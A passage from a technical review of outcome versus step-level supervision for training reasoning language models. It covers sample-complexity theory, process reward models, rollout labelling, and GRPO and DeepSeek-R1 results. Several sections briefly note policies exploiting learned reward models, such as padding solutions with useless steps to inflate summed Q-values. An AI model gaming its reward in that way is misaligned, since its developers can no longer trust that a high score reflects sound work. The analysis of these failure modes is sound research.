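examples. For the parity problem, an error of 10% and a failure probability of 5% give about 900. The bound is the same with or without the chain, so by itself it doesn't reveal any informational gap.

A gap appears when the only limit on the class is its VC dimension, D, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. The outcome learner may then need a number of examples proportional to D × T, while the learner with full chains needs about D × log T. For example, there is a class with D = 10 and T = 100 for which any learner given fewer than 500 final answers has, on at least one rule, an 80% chance of an error rate of at least 25%. This informational gap is polynomial, since it grows nearly in proportion to the length of the chain. For the threshold rule, Joshi and colleagues do not know whether the two learners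 need different numbers of examples.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how much a particular kind of chain helps. They compare the true rule with each rival that gives wrong answers on more than a share ε of inputs. For each rival they calculate

−log P(the rival's chain and answer both match the true ones),

and the smallest of these values, I(ε), is the chain-of-thought information. A learner with chains needs a number of examples proportional to 1/I(ε), while the usual rate for a learner with answers alone is 1/ε.

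Suppose the closest rival gives the right answer to 99% of problems but matches both the true steps and the true answer on only half. With answers alone, only one problem in 100 shows that the rival is wrong. With chains, I is −log 0.5, or 0.69, so the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples. This advantage is purely statistical, and it is largest when a wrong method usually produces right answers.

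By this measure, running-parity labels give no advantage on parity. The closest rival is wrong only in the last of the 32 positions, so its running parity matches until the final answer. The chain and answer together therefore rule it out half the time, as often as the answer alone. The direct count above still gave 20 examples instead of 70 because most other rivals fail earlier in the chain, and this measure covers only the closest one. Even with that limit, the measure supports the conclusion that running-parity labels help mainly by making the search easier.

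### Correct steps to copy or grades on the model's own steps

The proofs by Wies, Joshi, Altabaa and their colleagues, and by Kim and Suzuki, all give the learner correct intermediate steps. Later work also does this. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learners that see the full correct chain with learners that see only its last symbol. In the stronger form of supervision in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an adversary reveals the whole correct chain. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts the learner's output as a failure if any token in the chain is wrong.

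Teacher forcing gives the model correct steps to copy, and these can contain much more information than the grades that Lightman and colleagues' labellers gave to steps the model had written. Kim and Suzuki nevertheless call teacher forcing a form of process supervision and cite Lightman and colleagues in support.

In parity, the difference is small. Each step has only two possible values, so the label "incorrect" reveals the right one. First-error labels are slower than full chains because a model that guesses at random receives only about two step labels per attempt. It can still learn the hidden positions in order, using 20 attempts for each and 640 in total. Full chains require only 20 examples, but 640 attempts is still far fewer than a search through 10¹⁸ sets would need.

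Grading a written reasoning step "incorrect" rules out one of an enormous number of possible steps and doesn't supply a better one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model writes an acceptable step 10% of the time. If a grader checks each step and the model retries until one passes, the model needs to write about 100 steps to finish. If it learns only whether the whole solution is right, it succeeds about once in 10 billion full attempts. Step grades then provide much of the benefit proved for correct chains. But if the model writes an acceptable step only once in a million tries, the grades are of little use, whereas a worked solution would still show it what to write.

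Kim and Suzuki's result without teacher forcing comes closer to process supervision because the model builds on its own earlier steps. With the filter and rounded weights, it learns 32-bit parity in five updates. But training still compares each step with its true value, which a grader of free text would not provide. The proof also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where random variation in policy-gradient estimates adds a further difficulty.

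### The claim of an exact condition

One doctoral thesis, Guo's *The Deterministic Horizon* (University of Hong Kong, 2026), does study correctness labels on steps, and Guo claims to settle exactly when they help. The learner receives solutions of n steps each and must learn to recognise which ones reach the right answer. Guo claims that outcome labels require about n/ln n times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. According to Guo, this gap exists if and only if two models in the model class can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps, a condition called "chain non-redundancy".

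Such a gap would be polynomial, so, as Guo notes, it would not contradict Jia and colleagues. But the proof does not support it. In the main text, for n steps and T examples, the upper bound on the error with step labels is proportional to n ln(T/n)/T, and the lower bound with outcome labels is proportional to n ln T/T. Dividing the second by the first gives ln T / ln(T/n), which is about 1.5 for 20 steps and 10,000 examples and approaches 1 as the number of examples grows.

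The proof in the appendix uses different bounds and reaches a different conclusion. It shows only that the error with outcome labels is at least of order 1/log T times the error with step labels, which is compatible with step labels having no advantage or even being worse. The appendix then gives sample sizes for a target error δ that are proportional to log(1/δ)/δ for step labels and 1/δ for outcome labels, so step labels would need more examples. Its conclusion from these sizes is that the ratio is T/log T, where T is the number of examples, not steps.

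The argument about hidden errors also has a gap. Guo constructs models that have the same distribution of final answers but tend to make errors at different steps, and asserts that an outcome learner can find the unreliable step by a kind of binary search. If the distributions are identical, the final answers cannot guide that search.

Guo also reports that step labels were 4.8 times as efficient on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The advantage may be real, but it only weakly supports the formula, because one third of the number of steps would fit just as well. The thesis therefore gives no reliable condition for when process supervision helps.

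### When final answers become easier to use

Parity is still hard to learn through reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. If a policy earns 1 for the right final bit and 0 otherwise, the reward reveals the same label a supervised learner would see. A policy that has found 31 of the 32 positions earns no more on average than one that guesses, so the rewards don't reinforce its partial progress.

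Adding easier problems to the training data would make outcome labels easier to learn from. The answer to some of these problems would depend only on the first hidden position, the answer to others on the first two, and so on. Their final answers would be the running parities of the long problem. With 20 examples of each of the 32 lengths, a learner could find all the positions from 640 outcome labels and no step labels. Short problems could help a language model in the same way if they required the same steps as the long ones. A developer who kept only the hardest problems would lose this benefit.

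Parity is also an extreme case because partial progress doesn't increase the expected reward. In the bakery problem, a correct first step does. Uesato and colleagues' ORM shows that ordinary gradient training can learn a lot about steps from final answers, at least in grade-school mathematics. A computational gap is more plausible on long problems where a mostly correct attempt succeeds no more often than a hopeless one. Developers can check for this by comparing how often rollouts from correct and faulty partial solutions reach the right answer.

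## Can step rewards be made from outcome labels?

Rollouts can give a rough reward for a step without any human judgement of it. If rewards made this way work as well as human step labels, the human labels were not the source of the advantage that Lightman and colleagues found. Methods that avoid human annotators differ, however, in how much information they use. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) separates models trained on explicit step annotations from "implicit" ones that infer step rewards from weaker signals such as final answers. To tell an informational gap from an algorithmic one, it is more useful to ask what a method adds to the outcome labels a developer already has:

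- Redistribution adds nothing. It spreads the existing outcome labels over the steps.
- Rollouts add more outcome labels, which the developer collects from chosen points inside a solution.
- Outside judgement adds verdicts on individual steps, from a person, a stronger model or a proof checker.

If redistributing the outcome reward across steps worked as well as step labels on the same solutions, the gap on that task would be algorithmic. If only rollouts worked as well, the result would show that outcome labels are enough when a developer can collect many more of them and choose where the rollouts start.

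### Redistributing existing labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step rewards from an outcome reward model with a special form. They take two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as the reference π_ref and train the other, π_θ. The score of a solution y to a problem x is

r(y) = β log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where β is a constant. Training on final answers raises the score of correct solutions and lowers the score of incorrect ones. Since both models write one token at a time, the score is also a sum with one term per token:

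r(y) = Σₜ β log( π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ).

A step's implicit reward is the sum of its terms. If the trained model assigns the step "72 − 50 = 32" a tenth of the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is β log 0.1, or about −2.3β.

The running total up to token t also has a meaning. It equals

β log E_ref[ exp(r(y)/β) | y₍≤t₎ ],

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model could finish the solution. This follows because the trained model's probabilities for those continuations add up to 1, so averaging the ratio π_θ/π_ref over them leaves only the ratio for the part already written. The running total is therefore an average of final scores that gives extra weight to high ones. Rollouts estimate something similar, but here the developer doesn't have to sample any.

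The identity holds for any two models, even if one is badly trained. The step rewards are useful only if the final scores are also right for unlabelled continuations. In experiments by Yuan, Li and colleagues, the implicit models beat the baselines on MATH and cost less to develop. Adding step labels from Math-Shepherd, a rollout method, did not improve them further. This fits the view that outcome labels already contain the information in step labels, but it would also happen if the added labels were poor.

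AutoPSV, by Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), uses a verifier trained on final answers and tracks how its confidence changes from step to step. A sharp fall marks a likely error, and these marks become the labels for a process reward model. *FreePRM* (2025) instead copies the outcome label onto every step. In the bakery solution, this marks the correct multiplication in step 1 as incorrect. To limit the effect of such mislabeling, the model can put some probability on a third option, a buffer between correct and incorrect, when a copied label looks doubtful.

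Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a different group from Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, object that methods which add up step scores push every step of a failed solution down equally. They start instead from the all-success rule that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Their model gives each partial solution a probability pₜ that it already contains an error. It then combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

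p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Training compares p̂ with the final-answer label. The temperature α sets how strongly the weights favour the partial solutions with the highest error probabilities. If the model gives the four partial bakery solutions error probabilities of 0.05, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, their plain average is 0.71, while p̂ is 0.82 for α = 1 and 0.92 for α = 0.2. As α approaches zero, p̂ approaches the maximum, 0.95.

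Taking the maximum failed in the experiments, although it seems the natural choice for an all-success outcome. The last partial solution is the whole solution, so a model can predict the label from that one alone. The model's error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step, where they jumped, so the process reward model had become an outcome reward model. A larger α keeps some weight on every partial solution, which makes the model less likely to learn this shortcut.

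Jia, Fang and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough α, the model with the lowest expected loss labels every partial solution correctly. The proof requires a limit M on how much more often any set of correct partial solutions appears in faulty solutions than in sound ones. This means the policy that generated the data must finish without error from any correct partial solution with probability at least 1/(M + 1). On very hard problems, M could be enormous. The theorem doesn't establish how many trajectories the learner needs, so it doesn't conflict with Ren and Xie's exponential lower bound for all-success outcomes. It also doesn't guarantee that training finds the lowest-loss model, particularly since the researchers block part of the gradient to keep early mistakes from reinforcing themselves.

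### Collecting more outcomes with rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) samples completions from the end of each step and labels the step correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), which introduced model-induced process supervision (MiPS), instead labels each step with the share of completions that succeed. OmegaPRM (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) organises the completions as a tree search and looks for the first error by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the section that should contain it.

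These methods replace annotators with many extra outcome labels. With 10 steps and 8 rollouts for each, one solution requires 80 outcome labels. If the completions are as long as the steps they replace, the policy has to write 360 more steps, equivalent to 36 full solutions. Bisection reduces the tested points from 10 to about four and the labels to about 32, but it relies on rollouts failing much more often after the first error than before it. The public Math-Shepherd dataset contains about 445,000 solutions, which at 80 labels each would require about 36 million outcome labels. Comparing a PRM trained on this dataset with an ORM trained on 445,000 outcomes would therefore favor the PRM.

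The developer also chooses where the rollouts start, so they can test rare intermediate results far more often than ordinary solutions do. Suppose a policy reaches a useful intermediate result once in 1,000 attempts. Restarting from that result eight times gives eight tests of whether it leads to a correct answer, whereas getting eight tests from complete attempts would take about 8,000 of them. Restarting is easy for a text model with an answer key but much harder for an agent that has already sent an email or changed a database.

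Restarts can't help a policy that almost never succeeds. In the ten-step game with a single winning list, random completions after a correct first move succeed on average once in 512 attempts, so all eight rollouts will almost always fail. After nine correct moves, random completions succeed half the time, but a learner that knows those nine moves has already nearly solved the problem.

### Why Q-values can reward the wrong solution

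After estimating success rates from rollouts, a developer can reward each step with its Q-value (the chance of success after the step) or its advantage (how much the step changes that chance). These two rewards can lead to different policies.

Suppose a problem has two steps, and the first is a choice between actions a and b. The base policy always chooses a, which leads to a reward of 0.6. If it is forced to start with b, it chooses a bad continuation and gets 0, although the best continuation would give 1. The best policy therefore chooses b and then that best continuation.

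| Solution | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then its continuation | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| b, then the best continuation | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1.0 = 0.4 |

A learner that maximises the sum of Q-values chooses a and loses 0.4. On the first route, the sum counts the same chance of success twice, once at each step. If the solution had ten steps with a success rate of 0.6 throughout, the sum would be 6, so a learner could raise its reward by adding useless steps.

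The advantages don't have this problem. For text, the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. When the advantages are summed over a solution, the intermediate values cancel, leaving R − V(s₁), the final reward minus the value of the starting state. This starting value is the same for every solution to the problem, so the sums rank the solutions in the same order as the final rewards. In the table, subtracting 0.6 from the true rewards gives the sums in the last column.

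Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove the general version. For any policy μ, whether good or bad, using its advantages as rewards gives every policy π a total of J(π) − J(μ), so the best policy is unchanged. Their Theorem 6 allows for errors in the estimated advantages. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is ε on some distribution ν of states and actions, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

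2H × √C_sa(ν) × ε + ε_alg,

where C_sa(ν) is the worst coverage ratio for any policy and ε_alg is the error from imperfect optimisation. With ten steps, coverage of 2 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.28. For a language model, C_sa(ν) can be exponentially large, as in Theorem 1, so the guarantee is weak there even though the exact cancellation still holds.

Theorem 7 shows that a learner using Q-values as step rewards can lose at least a third of the maximum reward. In the two-step problem behind the proof, the best route earns 1 and another earns 2/3. The Q-values come from a policy μ that earns 0 after the first move of the best route and 1/2 after the first move of the other. They add up to 0 + 1 = 1 on the best route and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 on the other, so the learner chooses the other route. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that replacing the reward with Q-values, a common practice in language-model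 training, is "theoretically incorrect". Their result applies to sums of Q-values used as a reward and doesn't rule out using a Q-value once, to rank complete solutions or alternative steps from the same point.

Theorem 6's guarantee applies only to a learner that considers the sum of advantages over the whole solution, not to one that always takes the step with the highest advantage. In the table, b has an advantage of −0.6 at the first step and a has 0. A search that discarded low-scoring steps would drop b before reaching the continuation that makes it worthwhile. Because the sum ranks solutions exactly as the outcome reward does, advantage rewards can't lead a perfect optimiser to a better policy than outcomes would. Their practical benefit has to come from faster or more reliable learning.

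### Measuring progress with another policy

The size of the speedup depends on the rollout policy, which Theorem 6 leaves open. Step rewards add no information beyond the outcome if that policy fails from every partial solution or recovers from every mistake. In either case, no step before the last changes the policy's chance of success, so the advantages are zero until the last step, which receives the whole reward.

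Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, make the choice of this policy central to their method. They call it the prover policy and keep it separate from the base policy, the one they want to improve. A verifier learns to predict the prover's advantage at each step, and the reward for a step combines it with the base policy's own prospects:

Q^π(s, a) + αA^μ(s, a).

Here π is the base policy, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of progress. If the prover were the base policy, the second term would have little effect, because subtracting the same V^π(s) from every action's Q-value can't change the order of the actions.

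In the example above, a different prover can give the learner a reason to explore b before the base policy can complete it. Suppose this prover chooses a and b equally often and finds the good continuation of b in 80% of attempts. Its average reward is 0.7, so b has an advantage of +0.1 and a has −0.1. The combined reward is 0.1α for b and 0.6 − 0.1α for a, so b has the higher reward when α exceeds 3.

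Setlur and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that weak provers can improve a stronger base policy. The prover needs to succeed at different rates after good and bad steps, and those differences need to be useful to the base policy. A very strong prover may not meet the first requirement, because it can solve the problem whichever step it receives.

They report that search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than with ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy was more than 6% higher than with ORMs, and learning was five to six times as sample-efficient. These large gains required no human step labels, but they don't show how much comes from making better use of a fixed set of outcome data. The verifier learns from rollouts that start partway through solutions, which add outcome labels, and the prover adds experience from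 a second policy. In the search experiments, the verifier guides a beam search, which keeps and extends the best partial solutions, while the ORM ranks finished ones. Counting only the samples used to train the policy also leaves out the rollouts needed to train the verifier.

The results weaken the claim that human step judgements are necessary. They don't show how well a learner trained on outcome rewards would perform with the same total number of graded attempts, the same prover and the same ability to restart.

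### Errors in rollout labels

One of the two kinds of error in rollout labels is sampling error, which comes from using few rollouts. With eight rollouts and a true success rate of 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Computing an advantage requires the difference between two such estimates, which has a standard error of 25 points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take 200 rollouts per step.

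The other error comes from treating a step's chance of success as if it were correctness, and more rollouts don't help with it. After the wrong subtraction in the bakery problem, one completion in ten still reaches 33 dollars. With eight rollouts, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds, in which case Math-Shepherd's rule labels the false step correct. With 100 rollouts, this is almost certain. On a hard problem, the rule can also label a sound step incorrect. If completions from a sound step succeed 5% of the time, all eight fail in 66% of cases.

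Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that PRMs trained on rollout labels generally performed worse and generalised less well than those trained on judgements from people or from a language model. They recommend keeping labels only where rollouts and a language-model judge agree. They also warn that best-of-N tests can hide the weakness, because a reward model gets credit for choosing a right answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

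ProcessBench, a test of error-finding, makes the weakness easier to see. It contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd's labels and tested it on the benchmark's four levels of difficulty. On grade-school problems, it located the first error in 42.5% of faulty solutions and accepted 97.4% of correct ones. On olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, it still accepted 91.3% of correct solutions but located only 4.2% of first errors. The model had learned to approve almost everything, which a rule that calls a step correct after a single lucky completion would encourage, although the training problems were also easier than those in Omni-MATH.

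These errors make it harder to explain why Math-Shepherd labels didn't improve an implicit reward model. The labels may have been redundant, or they may have been too inaccurate to help. Only a comparison with reliable step labels could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Labels from a proof checker

Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so rollouts can't label their steps in the usual way. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes the labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary mathematical prose and once as a Lean command. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the data. Lean checks the commands in order, and the first step that fails is labeled incorrect, along with all later steps.

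A Lean command can fail even though the mathematics is sound. A second model therefore uses the error message to attempt one syntax repair and to classify the failure as mathematical or not. After further filtering, the dataset contains 10,634 proofs with 152,005 step labels and no human annotation. The verifier trained on this dataset takes only the prose as input.

The researchers compared this dataset with PRM800K's human labels by training the same 4-billion-parameter model on each for 500 updates. They rewarded the model mainly for verdicts that agreed with the step labels. Higher scores are better in all columns, but each benchmark has its own measure.

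| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Labels from Lean gave better results than human labels on four of the five benchmarks. Part of the lead on LeanPRM-Bench arises because that benchmark comes from the same process as the training data, but this doesn't explain the gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. On ProcessBench, which uses solutions closer to those in PRM800K, human labels gave results eight points higher, and Lean labels brought almost no improvement.

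The comparison is weak evidence about whether people or programs provide better labels, because the texts differ too. The Lean data contains recent models' proofs, while PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions to problems with final answers. With equal numbers of updates, training also made about three passes through the Lean data but less than half a pass through PRM800K.

The Lean labels are less exact than one might expect from a mechanical checker. In an audit of the unfiltered data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly came from the formal language. Even in the two largest types they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Lean checks the formal command exactly, but the link between that command and the sentence beside it still depends on language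 models.

LeanPRM shows that useful step labels can come from Lean instead of human annotators. It doesn't show that outcome labels are enough, because Lean's checks of individual steps are still process supervision.

### Comparisons with the same labels

To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers have to keep the solutions and labels fixed and change only the training method. Several recent experiments come close. In the main experiment by Jia, Fang and colleagues, the first four models in the table below learned from the same 445,000 Math-Shepherd solutions. Two used only the final-answer labels and two used the rollout labels. One of the two rollout-label models, PQM (Li and Li, 2025), learns to rank steps by their chance of success instead of classifying each one. OmegaPRM used new solutions to the same problems.

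The first-error score is the average F1 on ProcessBench, which is high only if a model both finds errors and accepts correct solutions. Best-of-N accuracy is the average on MATH-500 over three generators and three values of N.

| Reward model | Labels used | First-error score | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards | Final answers | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| Weakest link | Final answers | 40.2 | 55.2% |
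| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| PQM | Rollouts | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| OmegaPRM | Rollouts | 30.8 | 46.1% |

The weakest-link model did better than the Math-Shepherd model on both measures despite using less information about the same solutions, so missing information can't explain the result. The two final-answer models also differ by almost eight points on first errors and more than five on best-of-N, which is algorithmic by any definition. A majority vote scored 50.2% on the best-of-N test, slightly above the implicit model.

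The first-error scores depend partly on tuning, which introduced a little step supervision. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried 20 temperatures and kept the one that scored best on the MATH portion of ProcessBench, which has human step labels. They used the same portion to set thresholds for implicit rewards, PQM and OmegaPRM, but not for Math-Shepherd.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, provide a second set of comparisons. Their method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first to make the right answer unreachable. The chance that a solution of T steps is still on track at the end is

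S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). A step with h = 0.02 costs 0.02 and one with h = 0.9 costs 2.3. Although the rewards add up to an outcome score, CRM isn't a pure redistribution method. It learns from Math-Shepherd's labels, including the position of the first error, so its information comes from rollouts.

The researchers trained all the models below in the same way and on the same dataset. The best-of-128 results on MATH-500 are for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and the beam-search results on the same benchmark are for a 7-billion-parameter one.

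| Reward model | Labels used | Best of 128 | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Final answers | 49.2% | 60.7% |
| Implicit rewards | Final answers | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| Ordinary PRM | Rollouts | 54.6% | 60.1% |
| PQM | Rollouts | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| CRM | Rollouts | 56.6% | 64.1% |

With the same rollout labels, CRM beat an ordinary PRM by two points in one test and four in the other. Moving from the ORM to the ordinary PRM, which adds rollout labels and changes little else, gained five points in best-of-128 and nothing in beam search. Implicit rewards beat the ORM in best-of-128 but fell eight points behind it in beam search, where step scores guide the search. Redistribution can evidently produce a good score for a finished solution without good scores for its steps.

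One ablation seems to favour the informational explanation, but it measures only how much one method, CRM, depends on knowing where the first error is. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed that position from CRM's training and kept the final-answer labels, best-of-128 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Restoring the position for 10% of the data raised accuracy to 47.6%. The ordinary ORM reached 49.2% from final answers alone, so the reduced CRM was making poor use of those labels, and a better outcome learner would lose less than 18 points.

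CRM also did well as a reward for reinforcement learning. Training with CRM rewards and no answer-key rewards beat training on final-answer rewards alone on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the scores correspond to 13 correct answers with CRM and 9 with final-answer rewards. However, CRM had itself been trained on rollout labels, so the two policies did not learn from the same information.

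Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the reward with potential-based shaping, a method that adds the change in some measure of progress to an existing reward without changing the best policy. That guarantee requires a true reward to add to. When they train without answer-key rewards, the total reward is log S(T), the model's own score for the solution. A policy can then earn more by exploiting the model's mistakes, so experiments are needed to show that it doesn't.

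Another experiment by Jia, Fang and colleagues tests most directly whether a model needs labels that show where the error is. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model in two ways on 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained errors. One version learned from human labels for every step, while the other learned only whether each solution contained an error. With solution-level labels and the best temperature, the weakest-link method scored 64.3 for finding first errors, close to the version trained on step labels. Other ways of combining the step predictions did worse with the same solution-level labels.

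They repeated the test on about 67,000 solutions from 14 subjects, including law, physics and health. The version with step labels scored 49.5 and the one with whole-solution labels 46.0. At this amount of data, removing the location of the error lowered the score little or not at all in mathematics and by 3.5 points across a wider range of subjects.

This changes how we should read the small-scale experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which step labels clearly beat whole-solution labels from the same labeller. At least part of that gap was probably algorithmic, because their ORM was trained without any attempt to find the faulty step. We can't tell how large a part, because the two experiments used different models and measures.

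But the whole-solution labels in the newer test were unusually good. The people who made them had checked every step, so they caught solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. To imitate weaker labels, Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labelled "correct". The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, but errors in real final-answer data may follow patterns that random replacement doesn't reproduce. The researchers acknowledge that their method still trails PRMs trained on human step labels. With final answers alone, part of the remaining gap may come from missing information about the reasoning.

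## Do step rewards still help in reinforcement learning?

Most of the comparisons so far tested a reward model on solutions written by a fixed policy, but in reinforcement learning the policy changes as it trains. A step reward could help by making the learning signal less noisy or by adding judgements that an answer key cannot supply, but it also gives the policy another reward to exploit.

### How an outcome reward reaches each step

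GRPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's weights in the direction

g = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × A(sₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and A is the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

When only the outcome is rewarded, the advantages are unknown, but training can use the final reward R in their place and the updates will still point in the right direction on average. The probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. If every action in a state received the same weight, these changes would cancel on average. Any part of R that doesn't depend on the action therefore averages out, including the effect of earlier steps. For the same reason, subtracting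 a baseline from R doesn't change the average update.

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of solutions to the same problem. Solution i in a group with rewards r₁, …, r_G receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

and every token of the solution gets this same weight. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If only one is correct, its weight is +3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

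Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts and slightly biases the estimate. Apart from that, equal weights assign credit correctly on average, but they add noise, and the amount depends on how the steps combine into an outcome.

### Noise and signal in two simple cases

Suppose first that a solution has H steps with independent rewards, each with variance σ², and that the outcome reward is their sum. If the learner weights each step by its own reward, the weight has variance σ². Weighting by the total instead raises the variance to Hσ², because the other H − 1 rewards add noise unrelated to the step.

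For ten steps with rewards of 0 or 1 at about even odds, the variance is 0.25 for a single step's reward and 2.5 for the total. If one action at a certain step earns 0.1 more on average than the alternative, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 200 trials of each action with step rewards and about 2,000 with totals. The number of trials grows by a factor of H, the number of steps, which Ren and Xie found unavoidable for additive outcomes.

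The source of the noise determines whether a learner can avoid it. If the rewards themselves are random, no learner can tell from the total which step was lucky. If the totals vary only because the policy made different choices at the other steps, a learner can account for those choices by fitting all the steps together. The least-squares fit in the ten-step game did this with one or two dozen trajectories. A policy gradient weighted by totals doesn't, so the extra trajectories it needs in that situation are due to the algorithm.

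In the second case, the outcome is 1 only if all ten steps are correct. The success rate is then p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀, and a small improvement in one step raises it in proportion to the product of the other nine. That product is 0.9⁹ = 0.39 if each of the other steps is right 90% of the time, but 0.5⁹ = 0.002 if each is right half the time. The same improvement therefore produces an outcome signal about 200 times weaker in the less reliable model, while correct step labels would reflect the full improvement in both models.

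The outcome signal for each step strengthens as training succeeds, because fixing one step makes the others easier to fix. Learning from outcomes can therefore start very slowly and then speed up. Longer tasks also need more reliable steps to provide the same signal. An outcome learner gets about as much signal per step from a 100-step task at 99% reliability per step (0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37) as from a ten-step task at 90%.

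### Outcome rewards at scale

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large test of outcome rewards. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model, with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Each solution was rewarded for a correct final answer or, if the problem asked for code, for a program that passed test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, was for following the required format. Each update used 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million graded solutions.

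The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, or 86.7% with a majority vote. Its solutions also became longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although it wasn't rewarded specifically for these habits. DeepSeek-R1, which also trained on some example solutions and went through further training stages, reached 79.8%.

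Starting accuracy matters because GRPO can learn from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 answers will be mixed in this way. Such groups are rare at one success per 1,000 attempts, as in the earlier example. In early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while larger models improved substantially. Size was not the only factor, however. A 7-billion-parameter model with mathematical pretraining later reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own instruction-tuned version. This is consistent with the all-success calculation, though the researchers attribute the early failures to repetitive text and poor use of long reasoning.

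DeepSeek's researchers also tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from a model may be unsatisfactory, and human labels don't scale.
- A policy inevitably learns to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes extra computing and complicates the process.

They found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning to be small compared with the resources required. Lightman and colleagues had tested their PRM only by ranking finished solutions, so the two results are compatible. The discussion of the failed attempt gives no scores, and the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the approach unworkable. Their reasons concern the effort of obtaining step labels and what happens when a policy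 trains against a model that predicts those labels imperfectly, so they don't imply that accurate labels would add no information.

Another experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* shows what outcome rewards failed to teach a smaller model. The researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, and a second copy only to imitate 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

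| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |

This resembles the theoretical results in which learners given correct chains to copy can learn tasks that are very hard to learn from final answers alone. But the chains here came from a larger model that had learned much of its reasoning from final answers, including skills the smaller model had not learned from them. The gap on these benchmarks therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the search more than a lack of information in the final answers.

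### Estimating step values during training

If the only problem with equal weights is noise, better estimates of the advantage should speed up learning with the same answer key. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, is designed to provide such estimates. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each partial solution. GRPO does well without a value network, which might suggest that credit assignment matters little for language models.

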